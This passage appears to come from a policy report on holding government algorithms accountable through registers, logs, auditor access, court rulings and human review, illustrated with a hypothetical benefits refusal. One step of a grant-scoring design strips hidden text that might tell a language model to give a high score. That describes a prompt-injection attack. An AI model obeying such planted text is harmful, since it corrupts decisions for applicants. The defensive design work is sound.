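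A published assessment shows how much the result depends on the person filling in the form. Employment and Social Development Canada uses machine learning to predict whether recalculating an old unemployment insurance claim would change the benefit, so that it can close files where nothing would change. In the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an older version of the questionnaire, the system scored 30 points, which placed it at Level I. Level I requires no peer review, notice to claimants or training, and it permits decisions without direct human involvement.

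The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes were not very high, although the clients were people claiming unemployment insurance. It reported that the model identifies "no change" claims correctly 90% of the time, and that the worst error would be to miss someone who was owed more. If one in ten "no change" predictions is wrong, closing 100,000 files would mean 10,000 mistakes, some of them underpayments. The department checks files manually at random and recalculates a claim if the client enquires. It also answered that the system would connect to other IT systems, which is hard to reconcile with its later statement, for which it earned a mitigation point, that the information stayed in a closed system with no outside connections.

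Anyone can find these problems because the department had to publish its answers and the points each one received. A US agency that labels a system "not high-impact" doesn't publish this kind of reasoning. But few Canadian assessments seem to be available. Das and colleagues cite a count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment, although some of the 303 may not have needed one.

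### The Dutch and British registers

A public register can omit most of a government's AI systems. In 2024, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government, of which about 5% were in the public algorithm register.

The register has since grown quickly, from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 by that September, according to a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). These figures don't show what share of systems is registered, because they include municipalities' algorithms and algorithms that are not AI. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, but the state secretary decided for the time being not to make registration a legal duty.

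The quality of the entries has not kept up with their number. The central government's internal auditor examined 37 entries from ten organisations, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results. The organisations nearly always filled in the administrative fields properly, but they left the impact assessment field empty in two-thirds of the entries, and under "considerations" they listed almost only advantages. An outsider could not follow a third of the entries. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm.

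Some systems are still not registered at all. The Dutch benefits agency uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. The Algemene Rekenkamer criticised it in May 2025, partly because staff who look for abuse could read advisers' notes from conversations with parents. In December 2026 the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

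Britain has no full inventory of government AI systems. *Government Departments* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records that when an MP asked in 2026 whether the government kept a register of its AI systems, the minister pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for publishing information about tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. The standard's narrower scope helps explain why the British list is much shorter than the American one.

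The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, and the number of published records rose to 59 by May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Of those, 53 had appeared within the previous year. By April 2026 there were 125, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later listed 136, from 73 public bodies. The growth took more than an instruction from ministers. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting did not mean teams would immediately submit their records.

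### Do registers make anyone answer?

*Designing transparency for government AI* defends registers by pointing to past scandals, such as the algorithm that estimated British exam grades in 2020 and Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which generated false debts. It argues that secrecy made many of these cases worse, and that if governments had published information early, the public could have helped find the risks before anyone was harmed. This would have worked only if the register entries contained the relevant information. Most entries in the Dutch sample list advantages but include no impact assessment, and entries like these would not have warned the public.

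Critics doubt that better entries would be enough. *Dutch Comfort* (2022), by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen, warns that a register can leave out a system's context and politics, making a tool with a documented record of harm look like neutral technology. Das and colleagues write that Canada's register offers "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but get no help in challenging what it does to them. A comparison of registers across 72 countries found that they rarely request information about appeals, risks or outside evaluation.

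The critics are right that publishing an entry does not hold anyone to account. In Bovens's terms, a register informs a forum, which must then act on the information. Dutch members of parliament acted as such a forum when they passed several motions about gaps in the register. Ministries then set deadlines, and the state secretary asked the internal auditor to examine the entries. That pressure did not get the childcare algorithm registered, but a system can attract scrutiny without an entry, and the national auditor and journalists examined this one.

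Registers are still worth keeping despite these criticisms. The 44 US reclassifications came to light because the government had published its inventory year after year, including the entries that made it look bad. Claimants are unlikely to read a register, but auditors, journalists and researchers do, and they need a list from which to choose systems to examine. The criticisms apply most strongly to a government that treats publishing a register as sufficient oversight.

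### What a usable entry contains

Das and colleagues recommend that each system keep the same public identifier from one release to the next, that old answers remain visible, and that agencies explain every move into or out of the top category. They also want agencies to describe human oversight as a set of working conditions, including what evidence reviewers receive and whether they can reject an output. For the benefits office's flagging tool, an entry along these lines might look like this:

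| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BEN-017, unchanged since 2023 and never reused |
| Use | Scores all benefit claims; a score of 10% or more leads to an investigation |
| Version history | Version 3 since May 2026, without the variable for house moves; the entries for versions 1 and 2 remain online |
| Classification | High-impact since June 2025, previously lower. Reason: an internal review found that a flag delays payment. The system itself did not change. Decided by the head of compliance |
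| Who can override | An investigator can dismiss a flag after reading the claim file; the system owner can suspend the tool |
| Challenge | Claimants can ask for a review by an official who did not handle the claim |
| Impact assessment | Update late, due March 2027 |

An empty field in an entry could mean that the office forgot the question, is still working on the answer, is not allowed to publish it or no longer has to give one. Some secrecy is legitimate. The British standard, for example, allows bodies to withhold details that would help people game a process. The office can still state in the entry that it has withheld something, and why, without revealing the details.

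The entry should also name the job of the person who can override the system. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs compared Nediser, one of its medical systems, to a junior radiologist who drafts reports for a senior radiologist to review. In 2025 it wrote only that the system always requires a "human in the loop", so a patient or an auditor can't tell from that description whether the human is a radiologist.

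## Keeping evidence of what a system did and getting access to it

An outsider can learn from a register entry that the benefits office uses a tool to recommend approvals and refusals, but not why the office refused a particular applicant. To explain a refusal, the office needs a record made at the time of the decision. Whoever checks the decision needs access to that record and sometimes to the tool itself.

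### Reconstructing one refusal

Suppose people qualify for the benefit if their regular income is at most €1,400 a month, not counting one-off payments. The recommendation tool estimates the probability that an application meets the conditions and recommends refusal if the probability is below 50%. On 12 March the office refuses an applicant who works part-time as a cleaner. To reconstruct that decision, an auditor would need the following record.

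| Field | Record for this application | What nobody can establish if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | Income of €1,620 for February, from the tax authority's file of 1 March; the applicant's payslip, showing €1,220 in wages and €400 in back pay | Was the information correct, and if not, where did the error come from? |
| Model and threshold version | Model 4.2; recommends refusal below 50% | Did the office use the version it had approved? |
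| Output | 31%, refuse | Did the mistake start with the tool or with the caseworker? |
| What the caseworker saw | "Refuse: income above limit" and a link to the payslip, but no score | Could the caseworker have noticed the mistake? |
| What the caseworker did, and why | Accepted the recommendation after two minutes without opening the payslip; reason: "income above limit" | Did the caseworker examine the case or only confirm the recommendation? |
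| Notice sent | Letter of 12 March giving the income of €1,620, the limit of €1,400 and six weeks to object | Did the applicant receive the actual reason, and when did the time to object start? |

The applicant was entitled to the benefit, because €400 of the income was a one-off payment of back pay. When the auditor reruns model 4.2 with an income of €1,220, it gives 74% and recommends approval. The model therefore worked as designed, and the error was in the tax authority's file, which had added the back pay to the wages. The caseworker could have caught this by opening the payslip, but nothing on the screen gave a reason to.

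The auditor can then search the records for other applicants with back pay. Suppose the same fault caused 90 of the tool's 300 wrong refusals. If the office hadn't stored the inputs, it could have corrected this one decision after a complaint, but it would have struggled to find the other 89 people.

The office has to store the income figure itself, not just a link to the tax authority's file. If the tax authority separates out the back pay in April, the link will lead to €1,220, and the refusal will look like a fault in the model. The office also needs a working copy of model 4.2, because the version number is little use if the supplier deletes that version. It has to keep records of approvals and unflagged claims too, so that an auditor can look for claims wrongly let through as well as those wrongly refused or flagged.

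The caseworker's stated reason is the weakest evidence in the table, because it comes from the person whose work the auditor is examining. The two minutes spent on the case and the unopened payslip are harder to dispute, although an experienced caseworker may need only two minutes for an easy case. AI agents carry out many steps by themselves, so they need a much longer record than this one.

Some of the evidence, such as the tests the office ran before approving model 4.2, is the same for all 10,000 applications. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep such evidence in a "Model and System Dossier", which would document each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The dossier would extend the administrative record, the file courts use to review an agency's decision. Caputo also wants a test for when an update to a system amounts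 to a change in the rule it applies. The agency would have to follow a formal process before making such an update. Raising the benefits office's threshold from 50% to 60%, for example, would leave the income limit unchanged but cause the system to recommend more refusals.

Under the same proposal, courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards. This would give agencies a reason to keep good evidence, but a judge would still have to find out how independent the audit was.

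### How long to keep the record

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The provider (Article 19) and the deployer (Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

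Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. A benefits tool's log could probably satisfy the Article without showing what the caseworker saw or why the caseworker agreed with the tool. The benefits office needs that information mainly because it has to give reasons for its decisions and defend them on appeal.

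Six months is too short a time to keep logs that may be needed in an appeal. Suppose a system logs a decision on 12 March, the office takes 12 weeks to decide on an objection, and the applicant then has six weeks to go to court. An applicant who uses all the available time objects on 23 April, gets an answer on 16 July and goes to court on 27 August. An office that deletes its logs after exactly six months will delete these on 12 September, probably before a judge has looked at the case. A national audit office that examines the year's decisions the following spring will also be too late.

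The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for its stated purposes. The regulation sets no fixed time limit, and the right to erasure doesn't cover data needed for a legal claim. The office can therefore keep records for appeals and audits, but it has to define those purposes in advance and delete the records when the purposes end.

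One solution is to keep different parts of the evidence for different periods. The office could keep each full record for two years, or until any appeal is over. It could keep a random sample of 500 records for five years, with names replaced by codes and access limited to auditors. Old models, thresholds, screen designs and test results usually contain little personal data, so the office could keep them for ten years. The AI Act already requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

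The sample would let an auditor estimate error rates, but it would rarely help an applicant who discovers a mistake after three years. Keeping everything for longer would help that applicant, but it would expose thousands of other people's income and household details to leaks and new uses. Keeping too little also causes problems. The Dutch auditors found that an agency had stored no data they could use to check a system for fairness.

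### Proving which model the office used

Someone with access to a log may be able to change it. The office may also want to prove that it used the approved model without showing outsiders the model. Cryptography can help with both problems.

The basic tool is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, and nobody can work out the file from the string. If the office publishes the hash of model 4.2 in January, an auditor who receives the model in June can recalculate the hash and compare the two to check whether the model is the same. Cryptographers call the published string a commitment.

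To commit to the threshold, the office combines it with a long random number, hashes the result, and gives the random number only to the auditor. If the office hashed the threshold alone, anyone could work it out by hashing each of the hundred or so whole percentages and seeing which one matches.

A commitment still doesn't show that the office used model 4.2 on a particular application. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* offers a design that would, for a funding agency whose language model scores grant proposals before a human panel decides. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's operator can't read. The process has four steps:

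1. The agency approves a model, a scoring guide and a set of instructions, and publishes their hashes with its signature.
2. When a proposal arrives, software hashes the original file. It then strips out hidden text, which might tell the model to give a high score, records anything suspicious and hashes the cleaned version.
3. The processor hashes the model, guide and instructions in the sealed area, and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is remote attestation. An outside verifier compares the result with the published hashes.
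4. The model scores the proposal. The sealed area signs a time-stamped bundle containing the hashes and the score, and the agency stores it in a log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

An auditor with the bundle can confirm that the approved model and guide produced the score, that the proposal was the one the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. The auditor doesn't have to see the model or the guide.

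A biased model or a badly written scoring guide would pass all these checks. The checks also depend on the processor's manufacturer keeping its keys safe and on somebody trustworthy maintaining the list of approved hashes. According to the paper, an independent body would be preferable because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. The paper presents a design but doesn't report a trial of it, and agencies would have to measure the loss of speed themselves.

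In the cleaner's case, attestation would have proved that model 4.2 had correctly processed the wrong income figure, €1,620. It would not have shown whether the caseworker opened the payslip. Attestation also covers only the applications the office sends through the sealed system, so an auditor would have to compare the number of bundles with the number of decision letters.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It proves mathematically that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the model. According to the paper, such proofs require too much computation for large language models. They would be much easier to produce for a benefits formula with a few dozen weights.

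### What each kind of access reveals

An auditor who has to find the back-pay fault without knowing about it in advance could learn different things from different kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the tool with invented applications | The recommendation changes to refusal at an income of about €1,400 | In real cases, the income figure can include back pay |
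| Reading the code and the model | The tool uses the total from the tax file and never subtracts one-off payments | How many people this affected, and whether caseworkers corrected it |
| Examining logs and case files | 90 wrong refusals have this cause | Why caseworkers didn't notice |
| Interviewing staff | Caseworkers have a daily target, and payslips load slowly | Whether the explanation holds across the office, unless the logs support it |

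Querying requires the least cooperation and lets the auditor change one detail at a time and see what happens. But a small test can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one in 200 applications, an auditor who tries 100 realistic ones chosen at random has a 61% chance of missing it (0.995^100). The supplier might also offer a test version that differs from the one in use, a problem that attestation could solve.

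Code is most informative for hand-written rules and simple formulas. For example, the faults in the Dutch probation tool were visible in its code. For a larger trained model, an auditor also needs the weights and the training data.

An auditor with only the first three kinds of access could not have explained the caseworkers' behaviour, and might have recommended a warning on the screen even though staff needed more time or a faster system.

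### When a supplier owns the system

An agency can show an auditor only what it has or can demand from its supplier. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study based on records requests to 42 US agencies. The study found that agencies consistently lacked basic information about their own tools, such as the data suppliers had used to train them.

Many US local governments now ask suppliers to describe their products on a standard form. The GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local agencies, created an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions, and more than 300 public bodies use it. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Agencies wanted the forms to help them assess risks, but suppliers often saw them as marketing or as a low-risk obligation. The answers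 often lacked the detail on design, testing and governance that agencies needed to make decisions.

Suppliers had reason to be cautious because disclosure is voluntary and often public, and a frank account of a product's errors could help a competitor or be used in a lawsuit. The coalition mainly checks that the answers are complete and leaves each agency to judge whether they are accurate, so an auditor has to check the claims in a completed form. The researchers still consider the forms useful for starting a conversation, as long as testing or an outside evaluation follows.

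An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. The benefits office could require the supplier to:

- provide all logs in a format that other software can read
- announce every new version in advance and keep old versions in working order
- let the office and its auditors run as many test queries as they need
- show the model and training data to the national audit office, in confidence
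- make its developers available for interviews
- hand over the evidence if the contract ends or the company fails.

M-25-22, the White House memorandum on buying AI that accompanies M-25-21, directs US federal agencies to include some terms of this kind. These let the agency keep testing and monitoring the system, require notice before the supplier adds new AI features, and protect the agency from depending on one supplier. The supplier may not use the agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent. A small municipality has less power than the federal government to insist on such terms, particularly when buying a standard product.

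### Two court rulings on secrecy

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to decide who gets a discount on their electricity bill. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO returns a green or red flag, and the company follows it. BOSCO gives no reasons for a red flag. Civio, a foundation that monitors public institutions, argued that BOSCO was wrongly rejecting widows and demanding from large families a form of consent that the rules didn't require. In 2018, Civio asked for the program's specifications, test results and source code.

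Spain's transparency council granted Civio's request except for the code, and two courts agreed that the code should stay secret. The Supreme Court overturned their rulings in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and ordered the government to give Civio the code.

The judges accepted that copyright protected the program. But the government had written it to carry out a public task, not to sell it, so disclosure posed little threat to the interests that copyright protects. The government could reduce the remaining risk by forbidding Civio to distribute the code or requiring it to keep the code confidential.

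The government's stronger argument was security. Its experts warned that attackers could study the code, break in and reach sensitive data, including whether an applicant was disabled or a victim of gender-based violence. The judges could not re-examine the finding that disclosure increased this risk. However, they pointed out that disclosure increases the risk for every program, so accepting the argument without weighing it against other interests would leave nobody with a right to see any code. They added that outside scrutiny can also uncover weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 tracing app.

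The Tribunal Supremo also held that an explanation of how BOSCO works was not enough, because Civio needed the code to check exactly whether the program follows the law. This reasoning is strongest for hand-written rules that the state owns. A company that sells a trained model to many governments has more to lose from disclosure, and Civio would learn less from its code alone.

An applicant who can't read code needs a different kind of help. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy, but the information the company gave her suggested her credit standing was very good. The company said trade secrecy protected the rest of the information.

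The judges ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because most people could not understand them. It may be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. The cleaner's refusal letter comes close to this, since someone who sees an income of €1,620 next to a limit of €1,400 may well remember the back pay.

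A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that a country can't pass a law that generally excludes access when a trade secret is at stake.

The ruling covers public bodies as well as companies, but only for decisions that rest solely on automated processing. The benefits office would argue that its caseworkers make the decisions. That argument may fail if the caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation, because the same court ruled in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision when someone else relies on it heavily.

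Under the two rulings, Civio can use BOSCO's code to look for faults that affect thousands of applicants, while the Austrian customer can use an explanation to challenge her own result. At the benefits office, an explanation might help the cleaner, but it would not reveal the other 89 refusals.

### What the Dutch police could not show

An auditor with broad access may still find that the evidence doesn't exist. The Dutch police use iTrechter to search data from sensors, such as cameras that read number plates, for patterns (called profiles) that might indicate a crime. When a vehicle matches a profile, officers decide whether to follow up the hit, and they need further grounds for suspicion before they can use their powers. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026) covers an audit of how a motorway team used the tool.

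The auditors tested 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor has to approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the team didn't record what its hits led to, so nobody could tell how many it had followed up or how many of those had produced a result. A missing "what the caseworker did" field at the benefits office leaves the same gap. Without a record of outcomes, the police can't show that the tool's usefulness justifies the loss of privacy for the drivers it scans.

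The police had never carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the auditors told members of parliament that all the profiles they examined had a clear purpose, but about half lacked an explicit justification for the personal data used. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination.

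The Algemene Rekenkamer also reported that the police could not properly show that all the IT systems behind iTrechter were secure. When members of parliament asked whether the police had explained this, the auditors answered that some software and equipment was out of date, so the police could not always show that they had applied standard security principles. The police have been planning to replace iTrechter for five years.

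The police therefore don't appear to have refused access, unlike the US agencies that withheld records about DOGE. A stronger legal right to inspect iTrechter would not have helped the auditors much, because the police would still have needed software that could produce the evidence. An agency has to consider this when it buys or builds a system.

### When secrecy is justified

Agencies that refuse access usually cite gaming, security, trade secrets or privacy. Gaming is a real problem for a tool that looks for fraud. If claimants learned that the tool gave higher scores to claims filed late at night, dishonest ones would file during the day. They can't easily change their age, so disclosing that the tool uses age would do less harm. Concern about gaming hardly applies to the conditions for receiving a benefit, since an applicant who learns the income limit and stays below it isn't cheating.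 Secrecy also doesn't fully prevent gaming. Grant applicants, for example, may be able to infer some of the features that raise a model's score from the proposals that win.

The other arguments also support keeping some things from the public. Passwords and details of unrepaired security flaws should stay secret, a supplier may lose money if competitors copy its model, and case files contain private information about applicants.

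These are reasons to be careful about what the office publishes, but weak reasons to deny access to an auditor who has a duty of confidentiality. The auditor can read files on the office's premises, work with coded names and leave without a copy of the model. The Dutch government cited the risk of gaming when it withheld SyRI's model even from the judges, and it lost the case.

Under controlled access, claimants have to trust an auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence, and the auditor may not employ anyone who can understand the model. A broad confidentiality agreement could also let a supplier block publication of a serious fault. The office should therefore make sure the contract lets auditors publish their findings and error rates without the supplier's approval.

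Controlled access also requires an auditor with the power and skill to use it. The Tribunal Supremo gave weight to Spain's lack of an independent authority to check that programs such as BOSCO worked correctly, which made Civio's access more important. A government has a better case for keeping code from everyone else where such an authority exists and does its job.

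## Having a person review individual outputs

The benefits office could truthfully say that a caseworker had refused the cleaner's application, but European law usually asks for more than a click.

### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to, and these come with safeguards. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so the office needs either a law that allows automated refusals or a caseworker who actually makes the decision.

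Adding someone who approves everything doesn't satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes EU guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without influencing the result.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after seeing her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had accepted this, the agency could have avoided the rules on automated decisions by leaving the last step to the bank, and the bank could not have explained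 a score it had not calculated.

It is less clear how this applies to a tool that only selects cases for checking. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) is the Dutch data protection authority's answer to a government question about tools that select tax returns and benefit applications. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) records that a member of parliament then asked whether the European judges were stricter than the Dutch authority. At the benefits office a flag delays payment, so a claimant could argue that the flag alone has a significant effect.

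Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), a high-risk system must be supplied to the deployer in a form that lets its overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its outputs correctly, and reject an output or stop the system. It must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between provider and deployer. The provider must make awareness possible, but a deployer such as a benefits office sets its caseworkers' daily targets, which can also affect how carefully they check outputs.

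The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. *Article 14* requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Britain now defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the British data protection regulator on automated decision-making (ADM), explains what that involvement requires. The reviewer should:

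- assess the decision at a point when the review can still affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

Reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* shows how one process can include decisions with and without meaningful involvement. A hiring manager may weigh up a successful candidate's answers but reject another with a click because of a low score. The same could happen in a benefits office if caseworkers read the file before approving a payment but not before refusing one.

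A separate safeguard is a review after the decision, which lets people challenge what a machine has decided. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls this "human intervention". It would have helped the cleaner only if they had asked for it after the refusal.

### What a reviewer needs

To correct the cleaner's refusal, the caseworker would have had to open the payslip, recognise the back pay and overrule the tool. Suppose caseworkers open the payslip in half of such cases, recognise the back pay in 90% of those, and overrule the tool in 90% of the cases where they recognise it. They would correct about 40% of the errors (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9). Training them to recognise back pay every time would raise this only to 45%, but getting them to open every payslip would raise it to 81%.

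Each step of a review depends on conditions the office controls. Caseworkers need information that the tool lacked or misread, time to look at it, the competence to recognise a mistake and the authority to correct it. They also need to be able to disagree with the tool without being worse off. If any of these is missing, the others achieve little.

Reviewers can have formal authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

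A competent reviewer knows how the system fails. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and the EDPS cites research in which exposure to such cases reduced automation bias. US agencies reported established operator training for fewer than one in five of their high-impact systems. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) tells organisations to re-examine their oversight whenever they update a system, since a change in its logic can make what reviewers have learned obsolete.

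Agencies can penalise reviewers for disagreeing with a system without meaning to. If a caseworker needs two minutes to accept a recommendation but fifteen to overrule it and write down the reasons, every override makes a target of 40 applications a day harder to meet. Asking for a short reason in both cases would reduce the difference. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (Data Protection Report, 2019) summarises the British regulator's 2019 advice that reviewers should feel confident they won't suffer for overriding a system. They should also know how often it could be wrong.

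Targets can also distort reviewers' motives. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because management rewarded the number issued. The EDPS uses the case to illustrate "fitting intentions", a condition from research on oversight that requires reviewers to try to reduce the risk to the people affected.

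### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Meeting these conditions may still not be enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

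Green first finds that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches. A nominal reviewer is enough to get round a ban on solely automated decisions. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. Police officers in London judged face recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release, and they are often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Requiring "meaningful" review doesn't solve the problem either, since training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

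The second finding is that requiring a reviewer makes a poor system easier to defend. Agencies and suppliers can praise the algorithm's accuracy while pointing to the reviewer as protection against its errors. If the system fails, the blame can then fall on the reviewer. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the scores can't improve sentencing if they aren't allowed to change any sentence.

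He proposes institutional oversight in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that its use is acceptable at all, that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. If people are to review its outputs, the agency would also need experimental evidence that they can do so, first from laypeople in a laboratory and then from the officials who would do the work. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers a model. Since 2018, its departments have needed the city council's permission to use surveillance technology.

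Green would sometimes want less human involvement, because too much could make the results worse when an algorithm is trustworthy and a decision needs little discretion. He would leave a decision entirely to people when it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. The benefits office might therefore automate a simple income calculation but have staff decide, without any tool, whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline.

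### The case for well-designed review

Much of Green's evidence comes from crime prediction and face recognition, where a reviewer often has no better information than the tool. A caseworker can check what a payslip says, whereas a judge has no way to look up whether a defendant will reoffend. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge objected that an automatic system is installed because it does a job better than its human operator, who is then asked to check that it is doing the job well. Her objection has less force when the reviewer can check the facts, because a caseworker who is worse than the tool on average can still correct it reliably where the file contains something the tool missed.

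Some evidence suggests that automation bias depends on who is tested and on what task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Those of the nine that did the same found much weaker effects. These studies are few, but they suggest that experiments with online workers may exaggerate the problem among trained caseworkers. Green himself mentions an evaluation of the Allegheny County child welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors.

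Defenders of human review also value it for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness, alongside non-discrimination. An applicant may want to explain an unusual situation to someone who can respond to it, even if the office's overall error rate stays the same. That is a good reason to offer a conversation, but it doesn't justify telling the public that the reviewer prevents errors.

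The EDPS takes a position between these views. Its 2025 paper examines twelve common assumptions about human oversight, including that a system will hand over difficult cases by itself. Most systems do this only if someone builds in a mechanism for it. In the cleaner's case, the tool could have compared the tax file with the payslip and warned the caseworker that the amounts differed. The EDPS also questions whether explanations help. In an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, incorrect recommendations with simple, readable explanations made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

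The EDPS nevertheless recommends several ways to improve review. Officials could make their own decision before seeing the system's recommendation, which Green also considers promising. Agencies could also build distrust into the institution, as Johann Laux suggests, by rotating overseers, deciding collectively, publishing tests of the overseers' performance and letting people challenge the arrangements in court. But the EDPS agrees with Green that review can't fix a system that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights. The main disagreement is over how confident an agency can be in a reviewer before testing one. Green says the agency should assume the review fails until tests show otherwise, which adds little work where it can run a trial with its own staff.

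### What experiments have found

Human review can fail if reviewers accept wrong advice because it comes from a machine (automation bias), or if they accept advice mainly when it fits what they already believe (selective adherence). In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both in the Netherlands. In their first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. Participants in the second experiment did show selective adherence, following advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group.

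The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither effect. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the result may not last.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether reviewers prevent discrimination, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in summer 2023. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier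 added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

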